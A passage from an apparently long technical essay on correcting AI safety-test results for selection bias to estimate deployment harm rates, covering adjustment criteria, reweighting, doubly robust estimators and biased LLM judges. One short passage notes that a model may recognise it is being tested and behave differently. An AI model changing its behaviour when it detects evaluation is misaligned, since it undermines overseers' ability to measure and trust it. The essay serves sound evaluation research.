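which is correct. However, the test contains only the 399 failures, so its builder has no estimate of the 0.31%. To get one, they would have to run the new model on a random sample of prompts that the earlier model handled well. Those prompts account for 77% of the new model's failures in the pool. No set can pass if hidden difficulty also has its own arrow into S.

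Unobserved differences can make an adjusted estimate wrong. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used results on the MATH problem set to estimate performance on two altered versions of it, adjusting for observable differences. The estimates were too optimistic for both versions, but less so for the version that changed only surface details, such as the numbers in a problem, than for the one that changed the underlying logic. On the graph, a T node points to a feature of the problems that the covariates don't capture.

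A test format that changes behaviour adds the arrow T → Y. No variable lies on this arrow, so no adjustment set satisfies the criterion. Recording the format as a variable turns the arrow into T → format → Y. The set {format} then satisfies the criterion, but the formula needs failure rates for the format that users will see. If every test prompt is multiple choice, the test results don't include those rates. The evaluator has to run at least some of the prompts in the deployment format, and has to do this for each topic if the effect of format differs between topics.

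If test inputs are selected because users complained about the model under test, there is an arrow from the outcome Y to selection S. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains that no causal effect can then be recovered without stronger assumptions about the form of the relationships between the variables.

A covariate can also differ between the test and deployment without needing correction. In a variant of their Los Angeles example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose researchers know each person's language proficiency but not their age. Proficiency depends on age and has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. If proficiency is higher in New York only because New Yorkers acquire language skills younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, but if it is higher because New Yorkers are older, the result may not apply. Researchers can't tell from the recorded data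 which explanation is correct.

The same thing can happen with automatic labels. Suppose a test is a random sample of traffic in which 1% of requests are risky. The model fails on 20% of risky requests and 0.1% of the rest, so its failure rate is 0.299%. The company then switches to a more cautious classifier, which labels 3% of the same traffic as risky. An analyst who reweights the old results by the new label shares gets 0.697%, although neither the traffic nor the model has changed. The label is a collider on the path T → label ← true risk → Y, so adjusting for it opens a path that was blocked.

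### Variables that the model influences

Follow-up messages and conversation length depend partly on the model. Their logged values come from conversations with models already in use, so weights computed from them may be wrong for a new model.

Suppose evaluators grade the last reply in each conversation, and some users escalate their demands after the first reply. With the current model, 10% of conversations escalate. The new model's first replies provoke users less, so only 4% would escalate. The new model fails on 2% of escalated conversations and 0.1% of others, so its harm rate in deployment would be 0.04 × 2% + 0.96 × 0.1% = 0.176%. Weighting by the current model's logs gives 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.29%, which is about 65% too high.

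Correa and colleagues prove that no valid adjustment set contains a variable on a causal path from X to Y, or any descendant of such a variable. This excludes escalation, which lies on such a path. It also excludes a model's recognition that it is being tested, because recognition depends on the model and affects its response. An analyst can still adjust for cues in the format that could lead to this recognition.

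The correct weights in this example are the escalation rates under the new model. Pearl and Bareinboim reach a similar conclusion about a biological marker through which a drug affects a disease. Under their assumptions, the weights are P\*(z | x), the distribution of the marker among people in the target population who take the drug. An unreleased model has no users yet, so its developer would need a pilot to estimate its escalation rates.

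Selection can make it necessary to adjust for a variable that the model affects. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to models in a pilot. Reviewers grade the first reply in some of the conversations, and they are more likely to pick long conversations. Persistent users have longer conversations and write opening prompts that models fail on more often, but nobody records persistence. The open path between selection and the outcome is S ← length ← persistence → Y, and length is the only recorded variable that can block it. The model also affects length, because slow responses discourage people from continuing.

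The set {response time, length} is valid if the model affects length only through response time. Length is then unrelated to the model among conversations with the same response time, as the weight condition requires. In practice, the content of the replies probably affects length too, which would make the set invalid.

The set also fails if an unrecorded trait, such as having a paid subscription, affects both length and which model people use in ordinary traffic. The company assigned the models in the pilot, but the weights come from ordinary traffic, where users chose their own models.

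Correa and colleagues describe the same structure in a hypothetical trial of a gene therapy for leukaemia. The therapy lowers patients' blood cell counts, which can lead to anaemia and infections, and patients with severe symptoms drop out. The symptoms share one unmeasured cause with the outcome and another with the decision to have the therapy outside the trial. The analyst has to adjust for symptoms to correct for the dropouts, but doing so violates the weight condition, so no set of covariates satisfies the criterion.

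### Algorithms for checking and listing sets

Checking the outcome condition takes one d-separation test, which runs in time proportional to n + m, where n is the number of variables in the graph and m is the number of arrows. Covariates that the model doesn't affect need no other test.

For other sets, and for experiments that vary several treatments at once, Correa and colleagues give an algorithm for checking the weight condition. It repeatedly removes a model-affected covariate that is independent of either Y or X, given the rest of the set. The set passes if the algorithm removes all the model-affected covariates, and fails if it reaches a point where some remain and none can be removed. This takes at most n² − n independence tests, so the running time is O(n²(n + m)).

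A second algorithm lists every valid set that uses only covariates known in deployment. It first discards variables on causal paths from X to Y, along with their descendants. It then picks a covariate and splits the search into sets that include it and sets that don't, abandoning a branch as soon as a test shows it contains no valid set. The number of valid sets can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so no algorithm can always list them all quickly. This one takes at most O(n⁴(n + m)) time to find the first set, and the same for each set after that. For a graph with 20 variables and 60 arrows, n⁴(n + m) is about 13 million, a small number of steps for a computer.

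A full list helps because some covariates cost more to measure than others. A developer may have a topic label for every conversation but would have to pay people to rate severity. In an example from He and colleagues, either of two covariates can complete the set, so a researcher who can't measure one of them in the population can use the other.

### When only some covariates are known in deployment

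The st-adjustment formula needs the deployment distribution of every covariate in Z. An earlier result from 2018 relaxes this requirement for data that suffer from both confounding and selection, where the sample and the target belong to the same population. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, divide Z into covariates K, whose distribution is known outside the sample, and the remaining covariates R, which are known only within it. Their formula is

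Pₓ(y) = Σ_{k,r} P(y | x, k, r, S=1) P(r | k, S=1) P(k).

The sets Z and K form an adjustment pair if the formula is correct for every set of probabilities consistent with the graph. This is the case exactly when the pair satisfies the generalized adjustment criterion:

- Z contains no variable on a causal path from X to Y, and no descendant of one.
- Z and S together block every non-causal path between X and Y.
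- K alone separates Y from S once the analyst has deleted the first arrow of every causal path from X to Y.

In the paper's example, a genetic condition affects whether patients recover, and people with headaches are more likely to go to hospital and so enter the data. Testing the whole population for the condition would be expensive, but the frequency of headaches is easy to find out, and it is the only data the formula requires from outside the hospital.

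Similarly, suppose a company has logs in which users chose between two models. Experts chose model A 80% of the time, and other users chose it 20% of the time. An automatic classifier labels all traffic by request type. The company samples 100,000 conversations, half of them about computer security, compared with 10% of all traffic. It asks only the sampled users whether they are experts.

| Request type | User | Share of users within type | Model A conversations | Harmful responses |
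|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Expert | 40% | 16,000 | 640 (4%) |
| Security | Other | 60% | 6,000 | 60 (1%) |
| Everything else | Expert | 10% | 4,000 | 16 (0.4%) |
| Everything else | Other | 90% | 9,000 | 9 (0.1%) |

Model A's raw failure rate in the sample is 725 out of 35,000, or 2.07%. Reweighting by request type alone gives 0.49%. Using the adjustment pair, with request type as K and expertise as R, gives 2.2% for security requests and 0.13% for the rest, so the overall rate is 0.1 × 2.2% + 0.9 × 0.13% = 0.337%. If the company had assigned models at random, experts would have made up the same share of each model's users within each request type, and reweighting by request type would have been enough.

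Outside data on more covariates doesn't always help. In one graph that Correa and colleagues analyse, the formula works with outside data on one covariate but fails if the analyst also uses outside data on another, because this opens a path between S and Y. A set of covariates that removes confounding also doesn't necessarily correct for selection. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* gives a graph with three minimal sets that satisfy the backdoor criterion, only one of which also allows recovery from selection.

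The 2018 paper gives an algorithm that lists every adjustment pair, taking at most O(n(n + m)) time between pairs, and a method that constructs a single pair in O(n + m) time. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) develops regression estimators based on the same criterion.

### Logs in which users chose the model

The company in this example could ask people about their expertise, but most logs don't record the traits that influence model choice. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) consider a reader who likes concise summaries, chooses a model known for them and then rates its output highly. Comparing two models' logged ratings would attribute the effect of the reader's taste to the model.

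Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data: a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on stored prompts. The experiment gives the expected score for each combination of prompt and output, without bias from model choice. The simulator gives the outputs a model would produce for each prompt. Averaging the expected scores over those outputs, and then over prompts, gives the model's value. They prove that the experiment and simulator are enough to estimate this value, and that the log only reduces random error.

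They tested how much the log helps using 48 news articles and summaries from 20 models. They drew artificial logs and experiments from the same stored summaries, and measured the average loss in summary score from recommending a model other than the best one. With 2,000 logged outcomes and 20 randomized ones, the experiment alone gave a loss of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 randomized outcomes, the experiment alone did slightly better, with a loss of 0.0121 compared with 0.0128.

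The proof assumes that a user's unrecorded traits don't affect the output once the prompt and model are known. Jin and Syrgkanis note that this assumption generally fails in conversations with several turns. They also assume that the prompts in the experiment have the same distribution as those in the target population. If the distributions differ, the analyst has to reweight the results, and must again choose the covariates using a criterion such as st-adjustment.

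For harm rates, the developer can often avoid the randomized experiment by running both models on the same logged prompts and grading the new responses. This works because a grader that reads only the conversation can't be influenced by anything about the user that isn't in the text. The experiment is needed when Y depends on the user, for example when Y records whether medical advice was safe for that particular person.

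### When no adjustment set exists

When no set of variables satisfies the criterion, a formula other than adjustment may still work. The general tool for finding one is the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions about interventions. The rules specify when an analyst may add or drop an observation, treat an action as an observation, or add or drop an action. Pearl and Bareinboim report that the do-calculus is complete for causal effects, meaning that if no sequence of these rules leads to a formula that uses only the available data, no such formula exists without further assumptions.

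Karvanen (2022), in *Generalizing experimental findings*, applied the do-calculus to the examples for which Correa and colleagues had found no adjustment set, including the gene-therapy trial, and recovered the effect in each. The solution for that trial also fits the pilot in which an unrecorded subscription affects both model choice and conversation length. Let z₁ be the request type, z₂ the response time and z₃ the length. The formula is

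P\*ₓ(y) = Σ_{z₁,z₃} Pₓ(y | z₁, z₂, z₃, S=1) Σ_{x′} P\*(z₁, x′) P\*(z₃ | z₁, x′, z₂).

The analyst picks one response time, say two seconds, and uses it throughout. Among ordinary conversations with that response time, the analyst finds the distribution of lengths for each request type and each model x′. The inner sum averages these distributions over the models in proportion to their use. Fixing the response time removes the model's influence on length, and averaging over the models removes the effect of who chose which model. The analyst then uses the averaged distributions to weight the failure rates in the pilot.

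In theory, any response time gives the same answer. Karvanen calls such a variable a trapdoor variable and shows that the choice of value matters in small samples. He simulated the gene-therapy trial, where the true probability of the outcome was about 0.711 and the trapdoor variable had two values. With 100 trial participants and a survey of 10,000 people, the average error was −0.009 when he used the more common value and −0.063 when he used the rarer one. With 1,000 participants, both errors were close to zero.

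Analysts don't need to derive such formulas by hand. Karvanen used do-search, a program that searches through sequences of the rules. It takes too long for graphs with many variables, but is fast enough for graphs of the size usually found in research papers.

The do-calculus can't correct the test results when the causal graph has a direct arrow from hidden difficulty to S. Two models could then have identical test results and other recorded data but different harm rates in deployment.

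Analysts can go further by assuming more about the shape of the distributions. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering an average effect in this way. One result covers distributions whose log density is a polynomial. Part of such a curve determines the rest, so the effect is recoverable even when a sharp cut-off removes cases according to their outcome. The paper states its results for continuous outcomes, so they suit a severity score better than a yes-or-no harm indicator. The analyst also has no data to check the assumed shape in the region that selection removed.

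All these methods except that of Qiu and colleagues require a graph. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) covers the case where researchers have learned the graph from data and can't distinguish between several candidates. Its algorithm either finds a formula for the effect that holds for every candidate or reports that the effect can't be identified in at least one of them. The formula gives the effect within the selected population. For a safety test, that would be the failure rate on the kinds of inputs that enter the test, not the harm rate in deployment.

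## Computing the corrected harm rate

An analyst who has chosen an adjustment set Z needs graded test results, the value of Z for each test input, and the distribution of Z in deployment, P\*(z). The evaluation supplies the results and usually the values of Z, but P\*(z) has to come from elsewhere.

### Where the deployment distribution comes from

Production logs are the most direct source. A company can label a sample of its traffic by request type without grading any responses, so it can use a large sample. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an organisation that stratified its in-house benchmarks by its own traffic, using Russian-language requests to a self-hosted corporate model.

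Outside researchers rarely have such logs. They can label public chat collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M instead, although the people in those collections may differ from a given product's users.

Published prevalence figures give a cruder estimate. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of a category's test prompts that a model does not refuse by the category's prevalence in WildChat. They illustrate this with four categories for Claude 3 Haiku, but two of their results don't match their inputs. For violence and extremism, 19.4% × 0.79% is about 0.15% of queries, not the 1.15% they report. For sexual content, 15.2% × 5.93% is about 0.90%, not 0.12%. With the arithmetic corrected, sexual content replaces violence as the largest of the four. The method also counts every answer as a failure, even a harmless answer to a mild question, and assumes that the test prompts in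 a category resemble what users ask about it.

### Whether open-ended use has a distribution at all

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs is not evidence that future inputs will follow it. What people type depends on their choices, the model's earlier responses, the interface and the surrounding workflow. Mukundan et al. write that "conversation history alone cannot identify the process governing subsequent user inputs". They accept that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution, but for other settings they recommend testing scenarios and making narrower claims.

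The objection is sound against a harm rate presented as a guarantee about future use, but much weaker against a rate for a stated traffic window, such as all English-language messages to one product in October. That traffic has already occurred, and the company can sample from it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, similarly argues that a benchmark result is never generalisable in itself and can only support a particular extension, to named cases under named conditions. Applying October's rate to December is a further extension and needs its own evidence.

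An analyst can partly calculate the size of that further step. If adversarial requests in the running example rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of traffic and everyday requests fell by the same amount, the deployment harm rate would rise from 0.175% to 0.255%, with no change in the model. The analyst can repeat the calculation for several past months and report the range. That range doesn't cover changes in how the model behaves on a given type of request, or new kinds of use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), which trained 81 models to study how changes in real users' prompts affect performance, calls robust measurement of those effects an open challenge.

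### Weighting

Weighting reaches the same number as the averaging formula by counting each test input more or less heavily. Define the weight as

w(z) = P\*(z) / P(z | S=1).

If Z is a valid adjustment set, then

E\*[Y] = Σ_z P\*(z) E[Y | z, S=1] = Σ_z P(z | S=1) w(z) E[Y | z, S=1] = E[w(Z)Y | S=1].

The estimate is therefore the average of w(z) × Y over the n test inputs.

| Request type | Share of test | Share of deployment | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
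|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 20% | 97% | 4.85 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Borderline | 30% | 2.9% | 0.097 | 120 | 11.6 |
| Overtly adversarial | 50% | 0.1% | 0.002 | 2,000 | 4.0 |

The weighted failures add up to 35 out of 20,000, or 0.175%. One more everyday failure would raise the estimate by 0.024 percentage points, while the same increase would require more than 2,400 additional adversarial failures.

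Unequal weights cost precision. The usual measure of the loss is Kish's effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals n when all the weights are the same. Here it is about 4,250 out of 20,000. The 16,000 borderline and adversarial prompts contribute little to the estimate, because they represent only 3% of deployment.

Each request type contributes a variance of P\*(z)² × p(1 − p)/n_z, where p is the type's failure rate and n_z is its number of test prompts. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these variances, about 0.049 percentage points, and everyday prompts account for 99% of the variance. A simple random sample of 20,000 deployment inputs would have a standard error of about 0.030 points, and a random sample of about 7,350 would match the weighted test's 0.049. Kish's formula gives a smaller number, 4,250, because it assumes that outcomes vary equally within every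 type. Almost all everyday outcomes are zero, so they vary very little.

An interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate is also unreliable with so few failures. With 4 failures in 4,000 everyday prompts, an exact 95% interval for the everyday rate runs from 0.027% to 0.256%. If the other two rates are held fixed, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.10% to 0.33%. If the everyday prompts had produced no failures, the formula would have given a standard error of only 0.005 points. Kaur recommends that laboratories report an upper bound in such cases. For n independent prompts without a failure, the 95% bound is about 3/n, or 0.075% for 4,000 prompts.

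However, the prompts may not be independent, because test authors often write many variations on one template, and a model that fails on one variation is likely to fail on others. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If the everyday prompts came from 400 templates with ten variations each and ρ were 0.1, the 4,000 prompts would give about as much information as 2,100 independent ones, and the standard error of the corrected harm rate would rise to 0.067 points.

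### Outcome regression and the doubly robust estimator

An analyst can also fit a model m̂(z) that predicts the chance of failure from the covariates, using the test results. They then apply it to N inputs sampled from deployment and average the predictions:

(1/N) Σ_j m̂(z_j).

With three request types and one fitted rate for each, this again gives 0.175%. The methods give different results when Z has many values. There are 600 combinations of three request types, 20 languages, five ranges of conversation length and search being on or off, and the four everyday failures would be spread among the 200 combinations for everyday requests. A regression can pool information by assuming, for example, that long conversations raise the odds of failure by the same factor in every language. It also produces predictions for combinations missing from the test, and these look no different from predictions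 based on data.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the regression and uses the weighted test results to correct it:

(1/N) Σ_j m̂(z_j) + (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(z_i) [y_i − m̂(z_i)].

The second sum is the weighted average of the regression's errors on the test inputs. Let m be the true failure rate for each z, and w the true weight. The deployment average of any function of z equals its w-weighted average over the test distribution, so the expected error of the whole estimate simplifies to

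E[(ŵ − w)(m − m̂) | S=1].

This is zero if either the weights or the predictions are right, which gives the estimator its name.

Suppose the regression puts the everyday failure rate at 0.12% instead of 0.1%, and the estimated everyday weight is 3.88 instead of 4.85. Regression alone gives 0.194% and weighting alone gives 0.156%, each about 0.019 points from the true value. The doubly robust estimate is 0.179%, off by 0.004 points. But it can also be worse than weighting alone. If the regression had put the everyday rate at 0.3%, the doubly robust estimate would have been off by 0.039 points, twice the error of weighting.

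Analysts normally fit m̂ and ŵ on one part of the data, apply them to the rest, and then swap the parts. This is called cross-fitting. A flexible model can nearly memorise the failures it was fitted to, so without cross-fitting its errors would look too small.

*Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) proves that, under overlap and related conditions, the doubly robust estimate is approximately normal in large samples even when the analyst has to estimate the weights. In the paper's setting, which resembles a safety test, a platform has covariates for all its users but can survey only an accessible group.

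Prediction-powered inference, a popular way of combining a few human labels with many machine predictions, uses the same formula with every weight set to 1. *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from data that other models produced, points out that when the distribution changes, this estimate is unbiased only if the average prediction error stays the same. The average error probably will change if the test inputs were chosen for their difficulty.

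### When the covariates are text

Request type is a coarse summary of a prompt, so analysts may want to adjust for the text itself. They can't count how often each prompt occurs, because few occur more than once. Instead, they commonly use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates weights from embeddings because estimating them from raw prompts would be infeasible.

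The analyst mixes equal numbers of test and deployment prompts and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability q of coming from deployment, the prompt's weight is q/(1 − q) by Bayes' rule. A prompt with q = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with q = 0.9 gets a weight of 9. At q = 0.999 the weight is 999, so a single failure on such a prompt in a test of 20,000 would add 5 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. If q were 0.998 instead, the failure would add 2.5 points. Few classifiers are accurate enough at the extremes to make either figure reliable. The conformal prediction paper limits the influence of extreme ratios for this reason, and analysts often cap large weights. A cap makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the selection bias in place.

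*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports how well its classifier separates the two samples, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the classifier scores a random deployment text higher than a random test text. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the samples. An AUC near 1 means the samples barely overlap, which is a bad sign for the correction.

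Embeddings also discard information. That paper's embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers cut the middle out of longer texts, which affected about 1% of prompts and 6% to 7% of responses. If the cut removes the sentence that makes a request dangerous, or if two prompts with similar embeddings differ in a short jailbreak phrase, adjusting for the embedding won't remove the selection bias those details cause.

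### When the overlap is too poor

Suppose the test in the running example had no everyday prompts. The remaining 16,000 prompts represent 3% of deployment. Many analysts rescale the weights to average 1, which would give a harm rate of 2.6%, about 15 times too high. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem. It would rise from about 4,250 to about 6,400, because it measures only how unequal the weights are among the inputs in the test. The analyst has to compare the covariates in the test and in deployment directly to see that 97% of deployment is missing.

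Landesberg and Narayan (2025) encountered this problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They collected responses from five model configurations to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They then tried to estimate the quality of the other configurations from the base configuration's responses alone, weighting each response by how much more likely another configuration was than the base to have written it. For three configurations that behaved differently from the base, smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the responses to more than 80%. Yet the method ordered pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Only 19% to 49% of the base configuration's responses fell in the range typical of those three. The likelihoods were also unreliable. Before smoothing, a copy of the base configuration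 had an effective sample size of 26%, when it should have been near 100%.

Generating and scoring new responses from each configuration put the configurations in the right order 94% of the time. A developer can nearly always do this in a safety test, because it has the unreleased model. The developer then needs weights only for the prompts, which usually vary much less than weights for whole responses.

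Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe software that Meta uses to decide whether weighting is safe. It compares the average of each covariate in the labelled sample and the population, and treats a gap of less than 0.1 standard deviations as negligible. It also checks the effective sample size, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, the share of the population that has labels, and whether weighting brings the covariates closer together. It then returns one of three verdicts: no correction needed, apply the weights, or the gap is too severe. For a severe gap, the researchers recommend labelling more of what is missing, narrowing the target population, or running a sensitivity analysis. No single check is enough to decide whether weighting is safe. In the running example, the largest weight is 2,425 times the smallest, but this is harmless because the tiny weights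 belong to adversarial prompts, which the test over-represents.

Darmon and colleagues distinguish between weights that follow from a known sampling design and weights that an analyst has to model. Modelled weights failed in one of their own cases, where Meta wanted to know how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. It had expert labels for about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, drawn from a review queue full of flagged content. In the labelled sample 31.9% were scams, and weighting lowered this to 3.0%. (The company altered its published numbers slightly for confidentiality.) The effective sample size was too low for the software to accept the weights, so 3.0% is a best guess and the true rate is unknown. The order of the steps also mattered, since prediction-powered inference gave 10.7% when applied without first weighting the labelled sample.

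### A trial of the doubly robust estimator

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) tests the estimator on ratings of chatbot responses. An evaluator has ratings from one group of people on one set of conversations, and wants the average rating that a different population would give to different conversations. The covariates describe both the rater and the text. Some raters also drop out, perhaps because the material is upsetting, so the weight for a completed rating is ω/π. Here ω is how many times as common that combination of rater and text is in the target population as in the original one, and π is the probability that the rater finishes.

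The regression predicts human ratings from these covariates and from a "persona" rating, the score a language model gives when told to answer as a person with the rater's characteristics. Persona ratings are often poor substitutes for human ones, but the estimator uses them only as an additional feature. Inaccurate persona ratings therefore make the regression less accurate but do not necessarily bias the result.

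Dividing an estimate of ω by an estimate of π gives very noisy weights when the covariates are text. Guerdan and colleagues therefore estimated the ratio in one step, by choosing the function β that minimises

E_source[C β²] − 2 E_target[β],

where C equals 1 for completed ratings. At any given value of the covariates, this amounts to minimising πβ² − 2ωβ, which is smallest at β = ω/π. They call this objective a Riesz loss.

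The method assumes no "concept drift", meaning that the same kind of rater gives the same distribution of ratings to the same kind of text in both settings. This assumption is the same as the outcome condition, and the researchers did not test what happens when it fails.

They used three datasets and varied the difference between source and target, the dropout rate and the quality of the personas:

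- Synthetic data, for which they knew all the true functions.
- 1,000 real conversations from a collection called PRISM. The source conversations were on controversial topics that users had been asked to discuss, and the target conversations had no set topic. GPT-5's helpfulness ratings, from 1 to 100, stood in for human ratings.
- Conversations from a safety dataset called DICES, with human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. Each source conversation involved one type of harm, and the target conversations involved several.

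For PRISM and DICES, the researchers reduced each text embedding to 15 numbers. The table gives the average error and, in brackets, how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 0.73 (6%) | 1.30 (0%) | 0.10 (0%) |
| Weighting alone | 0.48 (0%) | 25.49 (0%) | 0.17 (7%) |
| Regression alone | 0.06 (44%) | 0.83 (2%) | 0.05 (4%) |
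| PPI++ (prediction-powered) | 0.69 (3%) | 1.03 (0%) | 0.06 (1%) |
| RePPI (prediction-powered) | 0.10 (56%) | 0.63 (66%) | 0.04 (40%) |
| Doubly robust, separate ω and π | 0.07 (85%) | 0.68 (82%) | 0.05 (32%) |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 0.03 (100%) | 0.46 (93%) | 0.02 (86%) |

The doubly robust estimator with the Riesz loss had the smallest error and the best coverage on all three datasets, though 86% coverage is still short of 95%. Weighting alone did worse than no correction on both text datasets. On PRISM it was off by 25 points on a 100-point scale, so although weighting is the easiest method to explain, it may be the most dangerous one to use with text. Regression alone had fairly small errors, but its intervals were far too narrow.

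These results may be optimistic for harm rates. Every rating from 1 to 100 provides information, whereas a harm indicator with a rate of 0.1% is zero for 999 responses in 1,000. Four everyday failures provide very little data for fitting a regression.

### Responses that nobody graded

Missing grades need a separate correction when graders skip some kinds of response more often than others. Suppose a model answers 2,000 prompts of one type, giving 1,000 short responses and 1,000 long ones. Graders grade all the short responses and find 10 failures, but have time to grade only 200 of the long ones, and find 10 failures there too. The failure rate among graded responses is 20/1,200, or 1.7%. Each graded long response represents five long responses, so the corrected rate is (10 + 5 × 10)/2,000 = 3%. To estimate the rate in deployment, the analyst multiplies each graded response's factor (1 for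 short, 5 for long) by the weight for its prompt.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, derive a doubly robust estimator that makes both corrections. With D = 1 for graded cases, π(x) the probability of a grade in the test setting, and L the loss (here the harm indicator), the quantity it estimates is

E_source[w(X) × D/π(X) × L].

To their knowledge, this is the first result to handle both problems when evaluating a model, although Guerdan and colleagues' weight, ω/π, has the same two factors.

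They tested it on records from American intensive care units, where doctors learn some outcomes only for patients they choose to test. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. When they simulated outcomes for real patients, so that they knew the true error, their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the difference in patients overstated the model's error, and by more when testing depended more on patients' characteristics. Correcting only for missing outcomes worked at a comparison hospital with typical patients but not at the other three. The estimator's advantage was smaller when they also counted random error, and at one hospital the intervals were too wide to pick a best method. With real outcomes, the methods sometimes disagreed substantially, but the true error was unknown, so they couldn't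 check which method was closest.

Ulichney and Coston also tested what happens when their assumptions fail. When an unrecorded variable affected both the outcome and the chance of observing it, every method became more biased as that variable's effect grew. The same would happen in a safety test if graders skipped responses because they looked harmful, unless a recorded feature explained which ones they skipped.

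### Judges that err differently on different models

If the grading rule is what trained reviewers would decide, but a language model judges the responses in their place, the model's mistakes also affect the measured harm rate. These mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.175%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of acceptable ones (its specificity). It will flag 1.16% of all responses, and most of those will be false alarms.

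The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, reverses this:

harm rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula gives a harm rate of 0.175% here, but this estimate assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are right for the model under test. Evaluators often measure them on an older model and use those values in the formula. If the new model's style lowered the judge's specificity to 98.9%, the formula with the old values would give 0.287%. If specificity rose to 99.2%, it would give a harm rate below zero.

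*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains how a judge's error rates can change between models even when it treats identical responses identically. The judge is more accurate on some kinds of response than on others, and the mix of responses can differ between models. The change in sensitivity from the old model to the new one equals the covariance, among truly positive cases from the old model, between the judge's accuracy on a kind of response and how much more common that kind is in the new model. Specificity works the same way, but among truly negative cases. If the new model writes more long, polite refusals that end up giving instructions, and the judge often misses these, the judge's sensitivity falls. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't fix this in general, because it makes the judge more reliable where it is usually right and less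 reliable where it is usually wrong, so the bias can grow or shrink.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested correcting a judge's results for AI agents with error rates measured on another agent. The correction increased the average error in the estimated difference between two agents' success rates from 4.3 to 6.7 percentage points, and it made the estimate worse in 58% of 180 comparisons. However, the evidence that judges' error rates differ between agents came mostly from one agent, Llama 3.3, which was involved in eight of the ten statistically significant cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that comparing models is more fragile than estimating one model's performance, because a calibration may not hold equally well for both models.

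In the check Landesberg and Narayan propose, an evaluator uses one model's responses to fit a function f that converts the judge's score into the expected expert rating. For each new model, the evaluator collects 50 to 200 expert ratings and tests whether the average residual, Y − f, is zero, where Y is the expert rating. If it isn't, the evaluator recalibrates f or declines to report an absolute figure.

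They tried this on the Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 in place of human experts, so the results show how well one model agrees with another. The calibration held for three configurations but failed for a fourth, which they had told to give unhelpful answers. The calibrated judge rated that configuration's responses far too highly, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini also overrated its own code, by 0.065.

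A calibrated score can pull the estimate towards the positive rate of the calibration sample, which matters for tests full of failures. In another experiment, where about half the cases were positive, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on samples with 30% or 70% positives, and their estimates were off by 0.14 in that direction. The Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within 0.007, although they were much less precise when the calibration and evaluation samples matched. A safety test with a failure rate of 10.62% is therefore a poor calibration sample for deployment at 0.175%. The analyst should at least weight the test inputs when fitting f and when averaging the residuals. The weighted average residual is the correction term in the doubly robust estimator, so an analyst with enough expert labels can add it to the estimate as well as test it.

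The residual test is much weaker when harm is rare. With a harm rate of 0.175%, a random sample of 200 responses has only a 30% chance of containing a harmful response. An evaluator would need roughly 40,000 expert labels to detect the drop in specificity from 99% to 98.9% that raised the estimate to 0.287%.

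## How forecasts compare with harm rates measured after release

Once a company has released a model, it can check its forecast of the deployment harm rate by grading a sample of real responses under the same rule. The only detailed published check of this kind appears to be by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They tested deployment simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Outsiders can't repeat the check because the conversations are private.

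### From old conversations to a forecast

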